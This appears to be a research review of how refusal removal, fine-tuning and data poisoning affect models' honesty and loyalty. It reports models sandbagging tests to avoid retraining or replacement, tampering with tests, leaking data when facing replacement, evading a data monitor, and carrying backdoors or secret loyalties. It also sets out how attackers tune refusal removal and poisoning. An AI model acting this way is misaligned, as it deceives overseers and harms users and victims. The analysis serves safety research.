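Training changed the refusal rate of one model, Gemma 4 31B, by less than one percentage point on average, and hardly changed its ability or coherence. But its deception score shifted by 0.425, enough to take a model from deceiving in 60% of cases to 77%. Someone who checked only refusals and test scores would have missed this shift.

### Models trained only to comply

Helpful-only models are the most direct test of what compliance training does. OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by filtering refusals and safety-related requests out of the training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query. Wang and colleagues asked it 44 questions and classified 7% of its answers as misaligned.

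About half of these answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for ordinary advice about a personal problem. Most of the rest were unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. OpenAI had trained the model to provide insults and instructions for self-harm on request, which seems to have led it to offer the same material unprompted. Such answers are bad for any user, including a criminal. But the faults stayed within a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general malice in its answers to the other questions.

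A misalignment rate of 7% also doesn't show, on its own, that harmful training data caused the misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. The comparison is loose because those figures come from different questions and a different grader.

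When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only model on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training. So a model with no trained refusals can still have a good deal of alignment, which supports the idea that faithfulness doesn't depend on refusals.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on ordinary, harmless human-written data, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, or roughly 21%. The bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Wang and colleagues don't know whether this would happen with other helpful-only models. If it does, a hobbyist who trains an unrestricted model to write better Python could make its existing faults much more common.

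A broader study, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, had less reassuring results. It came out of two training programmes for AI safety researchers and tested five models with weakened or absent refusals: three helpful-only versions of Claude, an abliterated Qwen model, and Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B.

Jinx was often egregiously misaligned on Betley's eight questions. Its answers included suggestions to commit crimes, wishes for world domination and sometimes hallucinated instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these were usually milder, such as a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. An attacker might welcome that wish in a chatbot, but it would be worrying in a very capable agent. Only their makers know how these models were trained, so the researchers couldn't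 explain why the models' answers differed so much.

The researchers trained three models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, plus some mathematics. The models showed some misalignment, which generally grew during training. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly became subtly misaligned, often expressing a wish for more capabilities. When the researchers replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no egregious misalignment. This is fairly good evidence that compliance data can cause misalignment, even though the assistant in those examples gives its users what they ask for.

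How much of this would hurt an operator? World domination sounds alarming, but an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a model would do with a real job. Several of the other findings matter more:

- Most of the existing models supported users who expressed delusions. A fraudster with a hopeless plan needs to hear that it is hopeless.
- Most of them went on helping with harmful requests even when their standing instructions told them to refuse. They could obey other instructions, so the training had apparently broken the ability to refuse instead of handing control of it to the operator. That doesn't bother a lone criminal, but it would bother a company that sells an unrestricted model and promises customers they can set its limits.
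- Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret about a harmful answer if the user asked about it afterwards. They had already given the help by then, so the regret cost the user nothing.
- The helpful-only Opus 4.5 did badly on purpose in simple arithmetic tests much more often than the ordinary version, when it had information that doing well would interfere with a goal in its instructions.

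The arithmetic result looks like sabotage, but it could equally be excessive obedience, because the model put its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Whether this harms the operator depends on who wrote the instructions. Someone running the model at home writes their own, but someone renting an unrestricted model from a criminal forum may be using the seller's instructions without having seen them.

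### The character that training brings out

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the reason a model that has learned to write insecure code would start praising crime. They used a sparse autoencoder, which broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million separate features. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice and picked out those that had become much more active.

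One of these features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when they artificially strengthened this feature, and the misaligned models became less misaligned when they weakened it. Several other features with the same effect related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

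One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including heroes, villains, experts and comedians, from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and one easy change is to strengthen a character who would give it. This also strengthens the character's other habits, which then show up in answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

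The most obvious kind of person to write insecure code is someone who is careless about their clients or wants to harm them. Examples of complying with harmful requests are more ambiguous. A locksmith who teaches anyone to pick locks might be a crook, but might also just believe that what customers do is none of their business, and an attacker wants a model with this second character.

If this is right, the tone of the training answers should matter as well as their content, and a little evidence suggests it does. A commenter on the helpful-only study describes a week of informal experiments with compliance training, in which plain, neutral answers to harmful requests caused much less misalignment than enthusiastic or explicitly obedient ones. Adding requests about torture and genocide to data on more everyday harms, such as weapons and drugs, did not make the misalignment worse. These results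 are unpublished and the comment gives no figures, so they deserve only modest weight. But they suggest that attacks like the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", which train a model to advertise its servility, may cause more misalignment than training it to comply in a neutral tone.

Bad-advice training also weakens the model's usual character. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that many of the features that became less active relate to answering questions and giving advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the start of each assistant turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all of the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Suppressing such features in the original model usually caused only limited misalignment, which suggests that they protect against bad behaviour but that their absence isn't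 enough to produce it.

The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a rival explanation. It compares safety training to a superego added on top of a text predictor. On this view, training on insecure code breaks the superego, and the model goes back to its defaults. That would be a problem for attackers, because they set out to remove safety training.

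The helpful-only GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the simple version of this view. It had never been trained to refuse, yet it wasn't broadly misaligned until Wang and colleagues trained it on bad advice. Its remaining training in helpfulness may have acted as the superego. Nobody can rule this out on present evidence, but if so, an attacker can remove the refusals without removing the superego.

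*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) further supports the character explanation, at least for one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Training on bad data from four unrelated fields used the same small set of internal directions, which the model already had before training. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

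Models trained on harmful data don't always describe themselves in a way that matches their behavior, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as harmful, while others identified as aligned AI systems. An attacker therefore can't find out what kind of model they have made just by asking it.

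### How much training it takes

An attacker has some control over how much emergent misalignment fine-tuning causes. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, to exclude damage that fine-tuning does regardless of content. Only two of the 12 met this standard in both training runs, and three more met it in one.

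The two models were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models tested, including GPT-4o, larger ones tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't really conflict. If larger models are more susceptible, the most capable open-weight models are also the ones that careless training is most likely to damage.

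Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In most of the affected runs, the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93.3% of the task and was still safe at step 8 of 40, but its safety deteriorated sharply afterwards.

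Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, compared with seven for general misalignment, and its decline tracked progress on the task more closely. Stopping early still avoided the loss in 11 of the 13. In the other two, the model became less truthful almost as soon as it began to learn, so there was no useful point at which to stop.

Misalignment was harder to prevent when models were trained on reckless medical advice than on insecure code. The medical advice made all 12 models misaligned on the main test, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because medical advice is closer in subject to the test's questions about safety and harm. Data that train a model to comply with harmful requests are also close to those questions. But an attacker doesn't mind if a model becomes callous about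 strangers, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful even after the medical training.

None of these studies tested early stopping on compliance data, but there is reason to think it would work quite well. The attack with 51 examples showed that models learn compliance quickly, and misalignment in the helpful-only study grew with further training. An attacker would probably avoid much of the damage by stopping as soon as the model mostly stops refusing, and would take more risk by training further to remove the last few refusals.

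The training method matters as well. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six methods on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. They tested whether models began to give answers typical of narcissists, Machiavellians and psychopaths. Standard fine-tuning clearly shifted the models' answers in this direction, but only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training. By comparison, fifty-one examples of 500 tokens each would total about 25,000 tokens.

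Two methods produced no significant shift at any length. One penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, much as *Heretic* does when it searches for a gentle edit. An attacker could use the same penalty but apply it only to harmless prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the other method to teach the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, the opposite of what an attacker wants. Because all the training data were harmless, the study can't show how well either method would prevent a shift during training on compliance data.

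The choice of examples can also make a large difference. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one 5% subset of a bad dataset gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave only 20%. Someone who downloads a collection of harmful questions and answers can't easily tell how much misalignment it will cause.

An attacker who does notice a problem may be able to fix it with little training. Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The misalignment was almost gone after about 120 examples and fully suppressed after 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels by the end. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such fast repairs.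 In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix a model almost at once, but this depended largely on the good and bad answers having different lengths.

### Careful and careless attackers

These results suggest that an attacker can probably remove a model's refusals and keep most of its obedience and honesty by training it briefly on plain answers and comparing the result with the original. An attacker who takes less care can lose some of that obedience and honesty without realising, so it matters which mistakes attackers are likely to catch.

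Attackers should notice open malice. If 7% of a model's answers to ordinary questions were bad, and the bad ones fell at random, someone who read 50 answers would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, bad answers cluster on certain topics, and a fraudster may never ask the model about some of them, such as their personal life. But Jinx is often egregiously misaligned, and it would be hard to use a model like that for long without noticing something odd.

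Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests meant to check their work. All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they had become more likely to sabotage oversight and to answer confidently when a question required a tool they couldn't use. Such an answer is a false report to the operator, and an attacker who asked only the usual misalignment questions would have missed this dishonesty.

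An attacker could cause something similar by accident. One of the models, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because the automatic grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests. The judges that reward compliance similarly miss convincing falsehoods, so a model trained with them might learn to make things up. No experiment here tests this directly, but it seems a more likely way for compliance training to damage honesty than the model becoming malicious.

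Betley's eight questions, the usual test, are a poor guide to deception more generally. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate from those questions with their own detailed scores. After training on misaligned mathematics, the rate averaged zero across the eight models, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Deception rose in every model they tested, though only negligibly in one, and it changed more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets. The researchers couldn't fully rule out that some of this reflected lost knowledge instead of a change in disposition.

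A repaired model can also do well on tests and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment. All three reduced or eliminated it on existing tests, but could leave misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts. A criminal's real work might provide such a context even if harmless test questions didn't.

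In the helpful-only study, researchers tried to fix the models by writing a description of a good helpful-only character and training them on questions about it. This reduced misalignment and made the models better at following instructions to refuse. Adding synthetic documents based on the description gave the models a more consistent character, but those models also did badly on purpose in the arithmetic tests more often. Occasionally they did so when nobody had given them a goal, after reasoning that they wanted to be deployed or to avoid having knowledge removed.

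That is the closest these experiments came to real disloyalty. The people who produced it were trying to make a model that served them better, and they had tests ready to catch it. Most makers of unrestricted models have no such tests and little reason to think they need them.

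## Experiments on dispositions laid down early in training

If attackers rarely try to remove a model's obedience and honesty toward them, the main threat to these traits is accidental loss. Developers might make this less likely by teaching good conduct earlier in training, in the hope that it will be harder to remove than refusals are.

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Midtraining continues this with a smaller amount of selected text. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Developers mostly teach refusals in post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining.

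### What a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how to behave from training text about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Only the material about AI in this text differed between the models. For two of them, it included synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the two models' training text.

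The researchers then gave each model 2,671 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
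| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 12% |

All four models had the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did much better than the others. The researchers had written the documents to match these scenarios, but the advantage also appeared on 1,503 questions that were drawn from a textbook and had no documents written for them. On those questions, the rates after post-training were 10% for this model and 39% for the ordinary one.

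The third row is odd because the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. When they added these documents only during midtraining or at the very end of base training, the rate after post-training was about 47%, as one would expect.

It may not matter much whether the good documents come early. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 14% after post-training, nearly as low as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on tests of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so the documents seem to have had a fairly narrow effect.

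These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than the word "aligned" suggests. The scenarios cover deception and deliberate underperformance, but also power-seeking, flattery and attempts by an AI to preserve its goals, and lying to a user counts the same as seizing resources from a stranger. In the successor scenario, the aligned choice is to follow the official specification, which doesn't show what the model would do for a thief who had rewritten it. The models were also too small for long tasks with tools, so the researchers could test only which action the models picked, not what they would do in practice.

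### Harmless training afterwards

The team's first results, from December 2025, suggested that early training could protect a model against accidental harm from later training. The team trained the post-trained models on about 120 million more tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The ordinary model and the one trained early on text about badly behaved AIs returned to roughly the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The two models with more favourable early text improved slightly.

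The proposed explanation was "alignment elasticity", a tendency for models to return to what they learned in pretraining. On this view, post-training suppresses earlier behaviour without replacing it. Further training without examples of good conduct weakens the suppression, and the model drifts back towards behaviour it learned from much more data. This makes an ordinary model worse, but it doesn't harm a model with favourable early data, because the behaviour that model returns to was already good.

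The result didn't hold up when Tice and colleagues ran a similar test for the revised study. They used 728 million tokens, about six times as many, and none of the models reverted. If models did revert, an attacker would benefit, because a model given good dispositions early in training would become more faithful as its later training wore off.

The result for the ordinary model isn't very informative, because post-training had only reduced its rate from 45% to 41%, leaving little to undo. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs provides a better test. Its rate had fallen from 51% to 27%, and it stayed near 27%. The revised study also used roughly ten times as much synthetic text, so it's unclear why the results changed. The longer test is probably stronger evidence, though the team trained only one model of each kind.

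If the revised result is right, a hobbyist who trains a released model to write better Python probably won't change its conduct much, whether the model learned that conduct early or late in training, but other experiments are less reassuring.

### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Some developers write a "model spec", a document that describes how they want a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about such a spec, then on examples of good behaviour. The idea is that a model trained first on the reasons for a behaviour will generalise correctly from the examples.

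In a toy experiment, two models learned the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

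The more serious test comes close to measuring faithfulness to the operator. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak the company's data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on a spec that encouraged calm about being replaced, first through midtraining and then through examples, cut the average rate of such misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in a newer one. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With many more such examples, the newer model did about as well without midtraining as with it.

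de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether the improvement lasts. They took two of the released Qwen models, one with the midtraining and one without, and trained both on harmless questions with answers in the model's own style. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, against 39% for the model with it. If the original training had cut misconduct from 50% to 10%, these losses would bring it back to about 45% and 26%.

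The midtraining helped but didn't prevent the loss. The result comes from a single run of each model and is hard to reconcile with the revised pretraining study, in which harmless training did not cause such damage. One possible reason for the difference is that the Qwen models had learned their good conduct from a fairly small, specialised set of examples.

The same harmless training also restored the models' scores on difficult science questions, which the earlier alignment training had lowered. A hobbyist who checked only those scores would think the model was improving, even though it was becoming more likely to betray its operator.

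Some further evidence suggests that early lessons persist in weakened form. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers taught a Qwen model concern for animal welfare in midtraining, then gave it 200,000 examples of ordinary post-training. It scored 46 on a test of this concern, compared with 29 for a model that never had the lesson and 66 for one that had it after post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) adds that two models with the same final preferences can differ in how easily later interventions change them, depending on what an earlier stage taught. If honesty works the same way, testing a released model won't show how well its honesty will survive editing.

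### Compassion and helpfulness training

The content of the later training also seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic examples in midtraining. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of coding, then asked both copies questions in which animals' interests were at stake.

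| Later training | Compassion score on 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Coding | 65.2% |

When a rancher asked about controlling wild horses, the model trained for helpfulness recommended culling and fencing and gave a price. The model trained on coding also suggested culling, but discussed the ethical problems and other options. Reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts lowered scores more, to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training, though the two versions used different reward models.

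Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve giving opinions and advice, whereas coding draws on other parts of the model. They also think that a model trained to please users learns not to raise concerns that users didn't ask about. But the helpfulness data were of uneven quality, and the model trained on them fell from 56% to 22% on the test's control questions, so some of the loss may be a general decline. The wider effect on moral reasoning is even less certain, because the gap between the two models on English questions was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another.

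An attacker's training data resemble the helpfulness examples more than the coding ones, because they show an assistant giving people what they ask for. Training on them should weaken a model's concern for third parties, which suits the attacker, and reinforce its obedience. The effect on honesty is harder to predict, because a model that has learned not to voice unwelcome thoughts about animals might also fail to mention the flaws in a fraudster's plan.

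### Harmful training

All of this later training used harmless data. Tice and colleagues also trained their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the early texts gave consistent protection. O'Brien, one of the researchers, says follow-up work on making models more resistant has had modestly positive results so far.

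Dispositions taught later in training may hold up better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward honesty, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and similar traits. They then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had the same bad-advice training but no reinforcement learning of any kind. The benefit might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits it rewarded.

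The model was also harder to push towards deception with prompts. That would hinder a fraudster who wants it to lie to pensioners, much as refusals do, so making good conduct broader and more durable could give attackers a reason to try to remove it.

### Models without refusals

No published experiment seems to have varied models' early training, removed their refusals and then measured their honesty towards the user. Results about refusals can't substitute for such an experiment. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the last part of pretraining changed how a model's refusals responded to later training, but had no stable effect on flattery or values.

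OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports the closest experiment. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. A third copy received neither set of documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, which made them helpful-only models in practice.

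On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. The researchers also tested for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, chosen because they tended to draw deceptive replies. Whether a model had read about good or bad AIs made little difference there or on most of the other conversation tests. The three models also showed no significant difference overall when they acted as agents, in tasks that included tests for falsified logs and cheating on impossible programming problems.

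The text used early in training therefore did little for honesty in the settings an operator would care about most. However, the models' scores improved during reinforcement learning on every conversation test except one about blackmail, even though that training didn't target good behavior. A model that has never learned to refuse can apparently still develop at least some honesty towards users. The experiment can't show whether removing refusals would damage that honesty, because these models had none to remove.

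Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and is testing whether good early dispositions survive more demanding reinforcement learning. The study's four original models are public, so anyone could remove their refusals and test whether the early training texts affect what the models tell their users.

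## Models built to deceive people other than their maker

So far, the people who damaged a model's honesty mostly did so by accident, but someone who modifies a model for others to use may have a reason to do it deliberately. For instance, the maker of a free coding model could train it to leave security holes in the code it writes for banks. A bank's programmers would be the model's operators, because they give it its instructions. The model would deceive them while still doing what its maker wanted.

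A model built to deceive people other than its maker is an exception to the claim that faithfulness to the operator survives tampering. It still fits the reasoning behind that claim, because the maker has kept the model useful to themselves. But that reasoning applies to the operator only if the maker and the operator are the same person or want the same thing. Criminals mostly use models that somebody else modified, so a fraudster who downloads an unrestricted model could be one of the people it deceives.

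### A coding assistant with a hidden loyalty

Suppose a maker removes the refusals from an open-weight coding model and publishes the result. The maker has also trained it to recognise payment software and leave a weakness there that the maker knows how to exploit. A payments company downloads the model and uses it for a year.

| Who | What they observe |
|---|---|
| The maker | The weakness appears in tests on the maker's own copy. After release the maker sees nothing, unless they attack a company and get in. |
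| The company's programmers | The model writes good code and describes it accurately. On payment software, the code passes its tests and the description leaves out the weakness. |
| A programmer who writes games | The model is free, never refuses and works well. |
| The developer of the original model | Nothing, because it can't see what people do with the weights. |
| The company's customers | Nothing, until someone steals their money. |
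| An investigator after the theft | The code contains a mistake of a kind that honest models and people also make. |

The game programmer may well recommend the model to others, and would be telling the truth about their own experience.

The maker gets much less from this model than an ordinary operator would, because they can't give instructions to a copy on someone else's machine and it doesn't report to them. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, the model has at most static alignment with its maker. If the maker switches from robbing payment companies to robbing hospitals, the released copies will keep weakening payment software.

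The maker also risks exposure, and the risk grows as more companies use the model. If 1,000 companies use it and each has a 0.1% chance of discovering the weakness in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The consequences of being caught depend on who the maker is. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems as actors who might plant hidden behaviour. A government that is caught faces diplomatic repercussions and perhaps sanctions, while an insider faces criminal prosecution. By the earlier calculation, an insider who stands to gain about as much as a government should want a more dependable model than the government does.

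### Getting hidden behaviour into a model

In an early demonstration in July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a small open model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company called it PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name very similar to that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The edited model answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

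PoisonGPT showed that a user could download an altered model without noticing, and that an ordinary test score wouldn't reveal the change. The model had no goal and served nobody, so it wasn't disloyal in any deeper sense. Ren and colleagues count a model as believing a false answer if it gives that answer consistently, so by their standard PoisonGPT was mistaken and Mithril did the deceiving.

A backdoor gives the maker more control, because the maker chooses the cue that sets it off. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code normally but exploitable code when a cue appeared. They then gave the models standard safety training. Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) says that the backdoors could survive this training. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model not to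 repeat it, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

Those models are old now, and the researchers put the backdoors in deliberately, so the study provides little evidence of how often real models have them. But it suggests that a backdoor could pass from one maker to the next. A hobbyist who abliterates a backdoored model is trying to remove its refusals and change as little else as possible, so would probably leave the backdoor in place.

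### Poisoning somebody else's model

An attacker without the weights can also try to plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means getting harmful examples into a developer's training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size they tested, though 100 were not. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the largest models, 250 documents amounted to fewer than two tokens in every million. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would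 make large models very hard to poison.

The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the cue appeared, which would annoy users but wouldn't help anyone steal from them. In smaller experiments, the team also planted backdoors that switched a model's output to German or made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

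Two things make the result less alarming. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened them. More complicated behaviour may also need many more examples. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to reliably produce a fixed sentence in response to a fixed cue with fewer than 1,000 examples. Teaching it to favour a particular politician in suitable conversations took about 60,000, and it then did so only about 70% of the time.

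Adding clean examples to poisoned training data can sometimes make the poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples with a cue and a hidden influence towards answering in German. These examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added many similar examples without the cue or the influence, the model answered in German up to 72% of the time if the cue was present, and never if it was absent.

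This is probably because the poisoned examples always combine the cue with the same task, so the model can't learn from them which of the two goes with the trait. Clean examples of the task without the cue show that the trait depends on the cue.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was smaller. In one experiment, when the cue was present, 6.7% of answers were misaligned after training on the poisoned examples alone, compared with 15.7% after training on a mixture of poisoned and clean data and 4.3% for an untrained model. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, and enough poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data. Still, a hobbyist could install a backdoor by mixing a downloaded dataset with their own data, even after testing the dataset by itself and finding nothing wrong.

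Screening the data doesn't reliably prevent this kind of attack either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to produce data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess how a company's monitor works. Screening is also only one of several defences Anthropic uses.

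That experiment produced a misaligned model, which isn't the same as a loyal one. General misalignment may be enough for an attacker who wants to wreck a competitor's product, because they will never have to use the model. An attacker who wants the model to serve them needs a much more specific result, and someone who has only slipped documents into another company's training data can't keep adjusting the training to get it.

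### From backdoors to secret loyalties

A backdoor can be as simple as a fixed response to a fixed cue, but a secretly loyal model may have to work out for itself what would serve the person it is loyal to.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the beneficiary the "principal" and distinguishes such loyalties by how widely they are active and how much freedom the model has. A model might act only when it encounters a password, or it might look for an opportunity in every conversation. Once active, it might always insert the same security hole, or it might choose whatever action would help the principal most. The payment-software model is fairly narrow in both respects, since it reacts to one kind of job and does one kind of damage.

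In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most serious use of such models, which is to seize power. They argue that the head of an AI company could use its AI systems to give models secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A head of state might deploy military AI systems that are loyal only to them. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

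The argument that attackers want a model to stay obedient and honest toward them fits a coup almost perfectly. Plotters would need AI systems that reliably obeyed a small group, told that group the truth and deceived everyone else. They could lose their lives if the systems turned on them or exposed them. A plotter who headed an AI company would also have skilled staff, the original training data and the means to test a model thoroughly, all of which a hobbyist lacks. But plotters might accept an unreliable model because the prize is so large.

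*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how such a loyalty might spread. A company could put a secretly loyal model to work on AI research, where it would tamper with the training of its successors to give them the same loyalty. This would require a model that understood its principal's interests and pursued them over a long time without instructions, and researchers haven't shown that anyone can build one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce loyalties much broader than those of Lamerton and Roger's models.

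### The nearest real cases

Published work on secret loyalties offers no confirmed case of someone deliberately planting one in a publicly used model. The closest example in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also describes a deployed model that consulted one person's views.

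In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans describes a subtler example from asking models how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, but not to users who said the same about Google or OpenAI. Claude didn't disclose the bias, and a user would reasonably have expected an objective answer.

Both examples suggest that a model can come to favour its maker without anybody intending it, and neither shows that anyone planted a loyalty. Such accidental bias would make deliberate cases harder to prove. If an investigator found that a model quietly favoured the company that built it, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bias was unintended.

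Xanthorox's creator and the group that sold discounted access to Claude both lied about which model their customers were getting. Neither needed to train a model to lie, which would have been more work.

### Does the deception stay on its targets?

To teach the payment-software model to deceive its users, its maker would naturally train it on examples of an assistant giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it. Training on that kind of data made GPT-4o broadly malicious in Betley and colleagues' experiment. If the payment-software model also started recommending bank robbery to people who asked how to make money, users would soon discover that it was malicious and stop using it.

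Lamerton and Roger provide the best evidence on whether a maker can avoid this. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would favour one politician. In all other conversations, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. The training data included contrast examples, in which the situation looked similar but the model refused to encourage the user. The researchers also trained one model without them.

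| Model | Acted on the loyalty when it should | Held back when the user's situation was wrong | Held back when it was another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
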